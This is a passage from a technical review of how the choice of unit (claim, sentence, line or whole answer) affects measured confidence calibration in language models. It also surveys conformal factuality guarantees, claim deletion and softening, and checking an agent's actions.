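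A fixed decomposer is therefore enough to show that one model is clearly more accurate than another, but not to show that a model meets an absolute standard. A rule that at least 78 per cent of claims must be right would pass the Curie answer if it were split into five claims and fail it if it were split into four, so the rule has to specify the decomposer as well as the percentage. Close comparisons need a second decomposer that makes larger or smaller claims. If the two models' ranking reverses under the second decomposer, the evaluator has no good reason to call either more accurate.

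## Whether confidence becomes more reliable as the unit shrinks

Suppose every answer contains two claims. The model gives one a confidence of 0.9 and the other 0.5, but claims at each confidence level are right 70 per cent of the time. If we average the two confidences, each answer gets 0.7, and on average 70 per cent of its claims are right. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated when we score whole answers, but its ECE is 0.2 when we score individual claims, because it is overconfident by 0.2 on half of them and underconfident by 0.2 on the rest. The claim-level AUROC is 0.5, because a claim scored 0.9 is no more likely to be right than one scored 0.5.

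Calibration can look worse for smaller units because averaging cancels errors in this way, but it can also look better. In this invented example, the answers are split evenly between the two kinds.

| Claims in the answer | Mean confidence | Share of claims right |
|---|---|---|
| Two scored 0.5, each right 60% of the time | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| One scored 0.5 and right 30% of the time, one scored 0.9 and right 90% of the time | 0.7 | 0.6 |

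Across all the answers, claims scored 0.5 are right half the time and claims scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten. The ECE measured by claim is therefore 0, but measured by answer it is 0.1. Researchers have to measure which effect dominates in real models.

### Calibration by claim and by answer

In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, Zhang and colleagues measured both. They tested models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families on three sets of prompts: 500 biography requests, 1,140 questions on 38 topics, and 7,917 things chatbot users had asked about. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked each against Wikipedia and Google Search.

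For three small models, they published ECE at both levels for five methods of scoring claims. An answer's confidence was the mean confidence of its claims, and its label was the share of those claims that were correct, as in the opening example. The table shows the ECE on biographies for two of the methods.

| Model | Agreement among samples, by claim | By answer | Model's own "True" probability, by claim | By answer |
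|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.355 | 0.340 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.137 | 0.085 | 0.248 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.109 | 0.054 | 0.265 | 0.148 |

Across all methods, models and datasets, the ECE is higher when measured by claim in 41 of the 45 such pairs, and lower by less than 0.01 in the other four. Averaging therefore usually cancels some of the error, but the amount varies widely. Averaging the "True" probabilities removes two-thirds of Mistral's error but hardly changes Llama's, probably because most of Llama's errors were in the same direction and so couldn't cancel.

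Zhang and colleagues also report Brier scores, which fall much more sharply. For Llama 3 8B on the 38-topic questions, the score for agreement among samples is 0.114 by claim and 0.011 by answer. Most of that drop would occur with any method. If a model gives every claim a confidence of 0.7, 70 per cent of its claims are right, and its errors are independent, its Brier score is 0.21 by claim but about 0.008 for answers with 25 claims, because the share of right claims in a long answer is usually close to 70 per cent.

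In the same experiments, four methods that scored Llama's biographies directly as whole answers had ECEs of 0.37 to 0.45, against 0.056 for averaged claim scores. For at least one of the four, the poor result partly reflects a mismatch between the question and the label. That method asks the model whether the whole answer is true, but the label is the share of claims that are right. If a long biography probably contains a mistake, the model should answer "False" even if nine-tenths of the claims are likely to be right.

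### The same answers cut two ways

Bouchard and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for ranking, because they split the same answers into both claims and sentences. Five models each wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each claim and each sentence against the relevant Wikipedia article. The AUROC figures below are for biographies, using the best kind of sampling-based method in each case.

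| Model | Best AUROC, claims | Best AUROC, sentences | Claims right | Sentences right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.68 | 72% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.69 | 73% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.70 | 65% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.65 | 79% | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.72 | 69% | 41% |

On the science and geography questions, the best AUROC was 0.67 to 0.72 for claims and 0.57 to 0.67 for sentences. When the researchers scored both claims and sentences by their support in ten fresh answers, AUROC was 0.05 to 0.12 higher for claims in all ten combinations of model and dataset, so the advantage doesn't come from choosing a different method for each unit.

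Sentences contained about five claims each. If 72 per cent of claims were right and errors were independent, only about 20 per cent of sentences would be free of errors. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 46 per cent of sentences were free of errors, which suggests that wrong claims tend to occur in the same sentences.

The comparison doesn't test claims and sentences on the same material. Bouchard and colleagues dropped subjective claims, since nobody can definitively verify them, but kept every sentence, because most sentences mix objective and subjective material. For example, the sentence "Curie was an inspiring teacher who won two Nobel Prizes" stays in the test whole, so the grader must decide how to treat "inspiring", while the claim-level test counts only the prizes. Some of the difference in both AUROC and accuracy may therefore come from the harder, subjective material left in the sentences.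 Repeating the test on sentences with no subjective claims would measure this effect.

These are also pooled AUROC values, so some of the 0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Flash could come from telling easy biographies from hard ones.

The researchers also averaged the unit scores for each answer and compared the result with the share of its units that were right. On biographies, scores based on support in fresh answers had correlations of 0.56 to 0.73 when averaged over claims and 0.25 to 0.50 when averaged over sentences. Using the minimum instead of the mean lowered correlations by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. But because the comparison was with the share of correct units, it doesn't show whether the mean or the minimum is better at predicting that an answer is free of errors.

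### Matrix entries and matrix rows

Amit and colleagues found the reverse. Their benchmark, SALT, needs no decomposer or verifier because each task has one exact answer, which a program can compute in advance. The main analysis uses six tasks: two kinds of matrix calculation, predicting a program's output, logical deduction, replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, and listing all the words in a passage that belong to one category. Together they contain about 55,000 atoms, the smallest parts with a meaning of their own, such as a single matrix entry. Atoms are grouped into lines, such as a row of the matrix.

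Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and computed confidence mainly from the probabilities of the tokens in each unit. Pooled AUROC was significantly higher for lines than for atoms. Within single answers, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 for atoms, so some were no better than chance at picking out their own wrong entries. In their summary for the ICML conference, they explain that a model may be able to tell that one line is riskier than another but not find the wrong item in it.

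The gap was small for DNA and much larger for listing words. The researchers don't claim to have a full explanation, but they suggest that the way they matched atoms to the correct answer may contribute. SALT compares the two lists position by position. Suppose the colours in a passage are "red blue green red" and the model writes "red green red". The model has left out only "blue", but its "green" and second "red" both count as wrong because each is one place too early. The model may have been rightly confident that the passage mentioned them. When the researchers allowed for such shifts, measured accuracy rose, especially on the logic task. They kept the strict rule for the main results because a correct number in the wrong cell of a matrix is still a mistake.

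Step-by-step reasoning made the models more accurate but made their confidence worse at ranking correct units above incorrect ones. Amit and colleagues reported that it improved the share of correct units by 78 per cent and ECE by 61 per cent, but lowered AUROC by 23 per cent. An appendix gives a much smaller median loss of AUROC, about 5 per cent for models trained to reason and 12 per cent when the prompt also asked them to reason step by step. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, though its direction is consistent. The loss may occur because the final answer copies conclusions the model has already reached in its reasoning. The model then gives the answer's tokens probabilities close to 1, whether those conclusions are right or wrong.

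### Why the two results seem to conflict

In both studies, a larger unit is wrong if any of its parts is wrong. The studies differ in how well the larger unit's score reflects its parts.

Agreement among samples is a poor measure of confidence in whole sentences. Suppose a sentence makes three true claims, and each fresh answer has an independent 0.6 probability of mentioning each one. Only about 22 per cent of fresh answers will support the whole sentence. Suppose another sentence makes a single false claim that 40 per cent of fresh answers repeat. The false sentence scores 0.4 and the true one 0.22, although each true claim would have scored 0.6 by itself.

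Token probabilities have the opposite advantage, because they can be multiplied along a line without losing information. Amit and colleagues found that the sum of the log probabilities, which ranks units in the same order as the product, gave the best rankings. That sum also falls as a line gets longer, and longer lines have more chances to contain an error. This effect of length alone can produce a respectable AUROC. Suppose a model gives every atom a confidence of 0.9, 90 per cent of atoms are right, and errors are independent. If half of its lines have one atom and half have ten, multiplying the confidences ranks the short lines above the long ones, and the short lines are more often right.

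| Unit | Confidence | Right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any atom | 0.9 | 90% | 0.5 |
| Line with one atom | 0.9 | 90% | 0.79 for all lines together |
| Line with ten atoms | 0.35 | 35% | |

The model's scores don't distinguish right atoms from wrong ones, but they separate right lines from wrong ones fairly well, entirely because the lines differ in length. SALT's lines do vary in length, but nobody has measured how much of the gap this explains.

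The studies also cover different ranges of size. A letter of DNA or a matrix entry is much smaller than a claim such as "Marie Curie died in Paris", and a row of numbers has no obvious counterpart in a biography. Both results would fit a pattern in which confidence becomes more reliable from atoms to claim-sized units and then less reliable from claims to sentences, but neither study tested this.

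The labels also differ, since SALT's are exact and Bouchard's come from a language model. SALT's results may not carry over to ordinary prose. Amit and colleagues compared how confidence scores ranked on SALT and on two established tests. The line-level rankings agreed fairly well with those on AIME, a mathematics competition, but only weakly with those on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

### When accuracy changes but confidence doesn't

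Changing the unit changes the share of units that are right, and expected calibration error (ECE) can rise or fall for that reason alone. When Bouchard and colleagues applied two methods to Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, ECE rose for one and fell for the other. One method used the confidence the model stated in each unit. The other had the model answer a question about the unit several times, and the score was the share of later answers identical to the first.

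| Method | ECE, claims | ECE, sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Identical replies | 0.42 | 0.10 |

The first row is consistent with a model that states a confidence of slightly over 0.9 for both units. Since 72 per cent of claims and 46 per cent of sentences were right, it would be overconfident by about 0.2 on claims and 0.45 on sentences. Scores based on identical replies are low even when a model can answer correctly, because it can word the same fact in several ways. They are far too low for claims but happen to be close to the accuracy on sentences. Neither row shows that a method separates right from wrong better for one unit than for the other. The AUROC for identical replies was poor for both, at 0.60 and 0.63.

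SALT shows the same effect across models. Higher accuracy went with better calibration among 34 models that got fewer than 60 per cent of units right, but with worse calibration among the 16 above that level. This pattern would arise if the typical confidence score hardly changed from one model to the next, since ECE would then be lowest where accuracy was close to that score. Amit and colleagues also found that the calibration benefit of reasoning disappeared once they took accuracy into account.

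SALT's ECE was roughly the same for atoms and lines. It was slightly better for atoms, but on individual tasks the difference was significant only for DNA and word lists. Many of the raw scores were not probabilities, so the researchers converted them, separately for each model, task and type of prompt. The conversion that gave the lowest ECE sorts scores into bins and replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin in a training sample. This corrects for most differences in accuracy before the ECE is calculated, so the similar results for atoms and lines are not surprising. The conversion also worsens the ranking, because units in the same bin become tied.

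Without that correction, calibration got worse as answers went on. The ECE of the mean token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to over 0.5 near the end. Models also made more errors later in their answers, so the token probabilities apparently did not fall along with accuracy. A single ECE for all the atoms hides this change, much as averaging hid the errors in the opening example.

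### Errors in the labels

If the verifier makes random mistakes, even a perfect confidence score will look imperfect. An appendix by Amit and colleagues works out by how much. Suppose there are $N$ units, half of them right, the true AUROC is $A$, and $e$ labels are wrong at random. The AUROC moves towards 0.5 by about

$$\frac{e}{N}\,|2A - 1|$$

With 10 per cent of labels wrong, a true AUROC of 1 becomes 0.90, 0.80 becomes 0.74, and 0.60 becomes 0.58. The highest values fall the most, so noisy labels also make methods look more alike than they are. Labelling mistakes on the worst possible units can lower AUROC further, by up to $2e/N$, or 0.20 in this case.

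This matters for comparing units because sentence labels are less reliable than claim labels. On a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's output, Bouchard's two graders agreed on 81.5 per cent of sentences and 91.8 per cent of claims. If the graders are equally good and err independently and at random, each mislabels about 10 per cent of sentences and 4 per cent of claims. Correcting for these errors with the formula would raise the AUROC for support in fresh answers from 0.68 to about 0.72 for sentences and from 0.79 to about 0.82 for claims, shrinking the gap from 0.12 to roughly 0.10. Random grading errors therefore seem to explain only a small part of the advantage of claims.

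Mistakes in judging correctness are harder to correct when they aren't random. Santilli and colleagues (2025) showed that changing how correctness is judged changes which confidence scores look best. The AUROC can be systematically wrong when the verifier and the confidence score share a bias.

Differences in length can easily cause this. Suppose a score depends only on length and is higher for short sentences than for long ones, and that 70 per cent of both are right. Its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Now suppose the verifier wrongly rejects a fifth of the correct long sentences because it fails to find evidence for every detail. If half of the sentences are long, the measured AUROC rises to 0.58, only because the score predicts the verifier's mistakes. Sentences are probably more prone to this bias than atomic claims because they vary more in length and content, though a decomposer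 that produces both long and short claims could cause it too.

### Changing how the model is asked

Researchers who change the unit usually also change the text they give the model when it scores the unit. For example, they may measure a sentence in its original place but put a claim to the model as a separate question. Kim and Kang's experiment, which changed only the context, shows how large an effect this can have, but it used short answers and so does not test the effect of changing the unit.

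The token probabilities of the answers had an average AUROC of 0.57 when they were computed after a bare question, and 0.76 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. That gap of 0.19 is larger than any difference between claims and sentences in Bouchard's main results. Kim and Kang held stated confidence fixed at an AUROC of 0.70, so it looked better than token probability after the bare question and worse after the original prompt. The evidence in both directions was strong enough to confirm such a reversal in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

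Whether the original prompt or the bare question gave the better ECE depended on the model's accuracy. The original prompt raised token probabilities above accuracy in every case, while the bare question usually left them below it. The original prompt's higher scores were closer to accuracy in 8 of the 10 cases where more than half of the answers were right, and in none of the cases where fewer than half were. Splitting answers into sentences can push accuracy below half, as it did for four of the five models on Bouchard's biographies, so a context that gives the better ECE for claims could easily give the worse one for sentences.

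Stated confidence also depends on wording. Kim and Kang gave models two accepted forms of the same correct answer, and confidence was 0.11 higher on average for the standard form than for a listed alternative. A decomposer generates the wording of each claim, so its phrasing may change the model's stated confidence without changing the claim's meaning.

Context can make confidence more reliable even when the claims stay the same. When Zhang and colleagues asked models whether claims about the chatbot users' topics were true, adding context raised Llama's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84 and Mistral's from 0.75 to 0.80. Researchers who scored sentences in context and claims without it could mistake the effect of context for an effect of unit size.

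### Which comparisons are fair

Comparing two confidence methods on the same units is straightforward if they use the same labels. Comparing one method on two kinds of unit is fair only if the answers, the source of confidence and the context stay the same, and both sets of units cover the same content. The labels should also come from one round of checking. If a verifier has labelled the claims, a program can mark a sentence right when all its claims are right, so the verifier doesn't have to judge the sentence separately. This works only if the claims capture the sentence's full meaning, so someone still has to check links such as "because".

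The larger unit's confidence score also has to estimate what its label measures. Zhang and colleagues test mean confidence against the share of claims that are right, so their results don't show that model confidence better predicts whether a whole answer is correct.

To allow for differences in accuracy, a Brier score can be compared with the score from giving every unit the same confidence. If a share $p$ of units are right, someone who knew only $p$ could score $p(1-p)$ by giving every unit a confidence of $p$. The next table makes this comparison for support in fresh answers on Bouchard's biographies, with the constant-confidence scores calculated from the published shares of right units.

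| Model | Claims: method | Claims: constant | Sentences: method | Sentences: constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Lower is better, so to two decimal places the method beats the constant on claims for four of the five models and on sentences for none. Claims keep a modest advantage after this adjustment. For GPT-4o, a constant probability would have been more accurate than the method's scores for both claims and sentences, even though the method ranked claims much better than chance. Its scores would need recalibrating before anyone used them as probabilities.

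Differences in length or difficulty can raise AUROC when units from many answers are pooled. Computing AUROC within each answer removes the differences between answers, but not those between long and short units in the same answer. Of these studies, only SALT reports within-answer AUROC, for tasks such as matrix multiplication. There is still little evidence on whether the scores that work best on pooled claims can find the wrong claim in a particular biography.

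## Which unit fits decisions to publish, edit, withhold or review

People and systems can do different things with an answer, so they need confidence scores for different pieces of it.

| Decision | Unit whose confidence matters |
|---|---|
| Stop, or look something up while writing | The span being written |
| Delete, correct or soften | The claim |
| Send, withhold or hand over to a person | The whole answer |
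| Approve an agent's action | The action and the claims it rests on |

Spans suit decisions during writing because later text may build on them. For example, a system should look up a doubtful birth year for Curie before the model uses it to calculate her age. How the system responds to a doubtful span also matters. When Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama 3.3 70B at doubtful tokens, it lost more than half of its correct answers. A system that searched instead would lose only a little time on each false alarm, so it could tolerate many more of them.

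### When a check pays

Checking a claim is worthwhile if

$$p \times C > k$$

where $p$ is the chance that the claim is wrong, $C$ is the cost of leaving the error in, and $k$ is the cost of the check. If a check costs £2 and an error would cost £100, it pays to check any claim with a confidence below 0.98. If an error would cost only £5, the cut-off drops to 0.6. If a check finds only a share $d$ of errors, the left side becomes $p \times d \times C$.

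The rule treats confidence as a probability, so it needs calibrated scores. Good ranking is enough only when a reviewer checks a fixed number of claims and the stakes are the same for every claim.

Suppose an AI system writes a briefing for a company that may appeal against a tax decision. It contains 25 claims, and each costs £15 of someone's time to check. One claim gives the deadline for the appeal, and getting it wrong would cost £10,000. The other 24 are background, and an error in any one of them would cost £20. All the numbers are invented.

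| Claims | Confidence | Expected loss per claim | Worth a £15 check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deadline | 0.95 | £500 | Yes |
| 4 doubtful background claims | 0.60 | £8 | No |
| 20 other background claims | 0.90 | £2 | No |

A reviewer who starts with the least confident claims will check the claim about the deadline last. The next table compares the options, assuming that a check always finds and corrects any error.

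| What the reviewer checks | Cost of checking | Expected loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £0 | £572 | £572 |
| The five least confident claims | £75 | £538 | £613 |
| Only the deadline | £15 | £72 | £87 |
| Everything | £375 | £0 | £375 |

Only the deadline is worth checking, and checking the five least confident claims is worse than checking nothing. But factual precision counts every claim equally, so checking those five would raise its expected value from 85 to 92 per cent, while checking the deadline would raise it by only 0.2 points. A company that rewarded reviewers for factual precision would therefore encourage them to check the wrong claims.

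A single confidence for the whole briefing would mislead them too. If errors are independent, the chance that all 25 claims are right is about 1.5 per cent, so a system that withheld answers likely to contain an error would withhold this one, even though one £15 check removes most of the expected loss.

The cost of real errors can vary just as much. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) cites a 2023 demonstration in which Google's chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet lost roughly 100 billion dollars in market value as the mistake drew attention, whereas most other errors in a chatbot's account of a telescope would have cost nothing.

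Weighting claims by the cost of an error also makes the result depend less on the decomposer. The company loses £10,000 once if it misses the deadline, whether the decomposer puts the date in one claim or three. Padding such as "the company exists" gets no weight because no cost is attached to it. But setting the weights requires knowing what the answer is for, which may not be clear from the text alone.

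### A guarantee for what remains

Instead of pricing each error, a publisher may want a fixed share of its answers to contain no errors at all. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to get this by deleting claims. Their method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns scores of unknown quality into guarantees by testing them on labelled examples. It works as follows:

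1. A model answers a set of sample questions, and a decomposer splits the answers into claims.
2. Each claim gets a score. In the best version, GPT-4 wrote five fresh answers and the score was the number that supported the claim.
3. People label every claim right or wrong. For each answer, the researchers find the lowest threshold that removes all the false claims, which is the score of its most confident false claim.
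4. They sort these thresholds and choose one high enough to have worked for the desired share of answers, with a small correction for the sample size.
5. For each new answer, the system deletes every claim that doesn't score above the chosen threshold, and a language model joins the rest into prose.

Suppose there are nine labelled answers, and their most confident false claims score 0.10, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85. The 0.70 comes from the claim "died in Paris" in the Curie answer. With $n$ labelled answers and an acceptable failure rate of $\alpha$, the method sets the threshold to the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ in the sorted list. For a target of 80 per cent, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the threshold is the eighth score, so the system keeps only claims that score above 0.70.

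If a tenth answer comes from the same source, its most confident false claim is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of the ten cases it scores no higher than 0.70, and the system deletes it along with any other false claims. In general,

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{every remaining claim is right}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Nine answers are too few for a 95 per cent target, which would require a tenth threshold when there are only nine. That target requires at least 19 answers, and a 99 per cent target requires at least 99.

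The method scores individual claims, but its guarantee applies to whole answers. It uses only the order of the scores, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that a surviving claim has a 90 per cent chance of being right. The guarantee holds however errors cluster within an answer, because step 3 looks at each labelled answer as a whole. The method therefore doesn't have to work out confidence in the full answer from confidence in each claim, which isn't enough to determine it. The drawback is a smaller sample, since 50 answers with 25 claims each provide 50 thresholds, not 1,250.

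### What the guarantee costs

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 using 50 biography prompts, 50 search questions and 50 mathematics problems. They labelled the claims themselves.

| Task | Answers with no false claim, before | After | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | ~25% | ~80% | About half |
| Search questions | ~75% | ~90% | About a quarter |
| Mathematics | ~75% | ~90% | About a tenth |

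They also tried guaranteeing only that at least a chosen share of the remaining claims would be right. This saved fewer claims than one might expect, and they describe the gains as small.

Deletion can also change what an answer tells the reader. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and added that it was unclear which one the user meant. The filtered answer described only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. Someone who wanted the American football player would get a short biography of the wrong man, with no hint that there were others.

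The guarantee assumes that the labelled and new questions come from the same source, that the labels are right, and that the model that joins the surviving claims does not add or lose any. It is also an average over many possible labelled samples. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data in half, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other, the share of fully correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A publisher who labels one small sample and keeps using the same threshold could therefore fall well short of the target.

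### Averages that hide groups

The guarantee also holds only on average across different kinds of question. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, tested it on biographies of 8,541 people written by two small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They used details from Wikidata, such as sex, to define 77 overlapping groups. The method hit its targets almost exactly across all the biographies, but within groups it missed them by up to 10 percentage points on average. With a target of 90 per cent, a typical group might get 80 or 100 per cent.

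Calibrating the scores of individual claims has the same weakness. A standard correction to Llama's agreement scores reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy to about 1.5 points overall, but the gap was still about 24 points in the worst group. These figures are square roots of the published squared errors. Including group membership in the correction reduced the worst gap to about 8 points. Setting thresholds by group also improved the guarantee for answers, though by less. Both remedies require a publisher to know in advance which groups matter and to label enough answers from each.

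### Claims that rest on other claims

Deleting claims one at a time can remove a step that later claims depend on. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives an example from the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, where "$p^2$ is even" is valid only if the earlier step "$p^2 = 2q^2$" is still there.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) requires each remaining claim to follow from the question, accepted knowledge and the claims before it. GPT-4o generates a graph showing which claims each claim depends on. At every possible threshold, the method removes the low-scoring claims and then any claim that depends on a removed one. The researchers choose the final threshold by testing these reduced answers, so the guarantee covers the connections between claims as well as the claims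 themselves.

On mathematics problems, about 90 per cent of the filtered answers met this stricter standard while keeping close to 80 per cent of their claims. But with a target of 90 per cent, only 64 per cent of the error-free answers contained the correct final answer. The rest left out the result the user had asked for.

A partial solution can still be useful. When the researchers gave the filtered steps back to GPT and asked it to fill the gaps, its error rate fell from 28 to about 11 per cent, compared with about 17 per cent when the steps came from the original method, which ignores connections between steps. The graphs weren't meaningful for biographies, where most facts don't depend on one another, and GPT-4o had difficulty drawing them for long chains of reasoning.

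### Correct because empty

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. If a system gives empty answers to 60 per cent of questions and half of its other answers contain an error, it still meets a target of 80 per cent error-free answers.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, examined this problem in systems that give the model a reference text. At high targets, many answers were empty or nearly so. They propose also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim, how many of those are free of errors, and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question. The last measure applies to the whole answer, and deleting claims can only lower it.

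They also tested what happens when the labelled sample doesn't match the answers in use. When they set the threshold with Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 claims and applied it to text from Qwen3-4B, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most of all in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding a similar share of false claims to the labelled sample restored the target level but left many more answers empty. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply when the labelled and new answers come from different sources, so these failures don't contradict it. A publisher who switches to a new model should therefore label a new sample.

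Small models that check whether the reference text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models did, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

### Deleting without a guarantee

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, who introduced the graph-based scores, also proposed a simpler form of deletion called uncertainty-aware decoding. It removes claims below a chosen confidence and has a language model rewrite the answer using the remaining claims. The method uses no labelled sample and provides no guarantee about the result.

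Bouchard and colleagues tested it on five models. Removing the half of the claims with the lowest confidence scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 72 to about 90 per cent. The filter therefore removed about 23 false claims and 27 true ones from every 100.

Whether deleting uncertain claims is a good trade depends on the value of the true claims lost along with the false ones. The cut-off follows the same rule as guessing on a test that penalises wrong answers. If a false claim does the reader nine times as much harm as a true one does good, it is better to delete any claim with a confidence below 0.9.

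Even with a higher share of correct claims, a whole answer may still contain errors. After deletion, about 12 of a biography's roughly 25 claims would remain, and if errors were independent, only 28 per cent of the shortened biographies would be error-free. A publisher who needs error-free answers would have to delete many more claims or check the answers.

Bouchard and colleagues warn that the rewritten answers sound more certain because the filter removes doubtful claims without marking the gaps. Their software therefore also reports the original answer, with each claim's score and whether the filter kept it. An editor can then see that the system removed the appeal deadline from the tax briefing, and look up the date.

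### Saying less instead of nothing

If a model writes that Marie Curie died in Paris, deleting the false claim also removes the correct information that she died in France. Goren and colleagues instead have the model write a series of less specific versions of each doubtful claim, and keep the most specific one that passes a confidence threshold.

| Version | Confidence | With a threshold of 0.9 |
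|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie died in Paris | 0.70 | Reject |
| Marie Curie died in France | 0.96 | Keep |
| Marie Curie died in Europe | 0.99 | Not needed |

They compared softening with deletion by measuring how much information each kept at each level of error. They estimated the information in a claim by how far it narrows down the people it could describe, so "born in London" counts for more than "born in England". Across five models and two sets of long factual answers, softening gave a better trade-off between error and information than deletion, by up to 36 per cent on their combined measure.

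A vague claim can also come with a guarantee. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) sample many answers to a question, group them by meaning and write broader and broader statements to cover more of the groups. In their example, a model that wrongly names Los Angeles as the largest US city instead answers "a coastal city". This is true of New York, the correct answer, but doesn't identify it. A 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o on factual accuracy by answering less specifically, which is a good reason not to judge such methods by accuracy alone.

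Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained models to choose the level of detail themselves. For dates and places of birth and death, they sampled 20 answers to each question and took the most specific value that at least 16 agreed on. If the samples gave different days but the same year, the model learned to answer with the year. If the samples agreed on nothing, it learned to say it didn't know.

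Their score gives −1 for a wrong answer, 0 for declining and up to 1 for a correct answer, with more for answers that narrow the possibilities further. For dates, they start from a span of 1,000 years, so a correct century scores 0.18, a correct year 0.54 and a correct day 1. Suppose a model is 95 per cent sure that Curie died in 1934. Giving the year has an expected score of 0.46, so giving the exact day is better only if the model is more than 73 per cent sure of the day.

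The table shows results for dates, with scores multiplied by 100. The middle column in each group comes from shortening the original model's answers to the year.

| Model | Correct: original | Shortened | Trained | Score: original | Shortened | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% | 75% | 70% | −24 | 15 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% | 84% | 70% | 20 | 29 | 38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% | 83% | 63% | −3 | 30 | 16 |

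Removing the day and month from Ministral's dates almost doubles its accuracy, so many of its "wrong" answers contained the right year. A label for the full date does not show this. Training gave the two smaller models a better balance of accuracy and detail than shortening every date did, but it did not do so for Gemma, the largest. On other kinds of question, training led Gemma to replace many refusals with wrong answers.

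Each question asked for a single fact, so this experiment doesn't show whether trained models would soften the right claims in a long biography. Softening also fails when the reader needs the exact detail. "The deadline is in the spring" is more likely to be true than an exact date, but the company needs the date to know when to file its appeal. For the tax briefing, it makes sense to soften or ignore the doubtful background and look up the deadline.

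### When the output is an action

An AI agent may read an invoice, compare it with an order and prepare a payment. The person who approves the payment needs to know how likely it is to be a mistake, and the confidence of the agent's average sentence won't tell them. Suppose the payment is right only if three claims are true:

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The goods arrived | 0.99 |
| The amount matches the order | 0.97 |
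| The bank account belongs to the supplier | 0.90 |

The mean is 0.95, but the chance that all three claims are true is between 0.86 and 0.90. The approver should see that range and the claim about the bank account, which is the one to check. If the payment is for £4,000 and couldn't be recovered, a 10 per cent chance of error means an expected loss of £400, which would justify phoning the supplier.

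For an agent, the whole action is a better unit than the individual steps. An agent can often notice a failed step and try again, so a task may succeed even if some of its steps fail. It can also carry out every step correctly and still pay the wrong supplier because it misunderstood the request. A step is worth checking separately when it is hard to undo, as deleting a file can be.

Some of the methods for text could also work for code and agents. Rubin-Toles and colleagues suggest applying their graphs to computer code, where it is often clear which parts depend on which. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) adjusts the level of detail claim by claim in agentic systems, instead of accepting or rejecting the whole response. This suits an agent's report better than its actions, because an action such as a payment needs an exact account and amount.

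### Scoring the reader's forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, propose a test that doesn't require choosing a unit of text. Someone reads the model's text and gives probabilities for the answers to related questions. The model counts as calibrated if those probabilities are calibrated.

Suppose a biography states that Curie certainly died in 1934 and that there is a 70 per cent chance she died in Paris. A reader who relies on the text should give Paris a probability of 0.7 when asked where she died. Over many such texts and questions, answers that readers give a probability of 0.7 should be right 70 per cent of the time.

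Band and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B to include statements of confidence in its text, then rewarded it for texts that helped readers make calibrated forecasts. In automated and human tests, it was much better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy, and similarly accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies, none of which were part of the training.

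This test avoids several problems with counting claims. Nobody has to split the text, so merging or dividing claims doesn't change the score, and padding doesn't raise it because nobody asks about the padding. If the scoring rule rewards informative forecasts as well as calibrated ones, omissions lower the score too, since a reader who can't find the year of death has to guess. Measuring calibration alone wouldn't reveal the omission, because a reader who always gives the average success rate is also calibrated.

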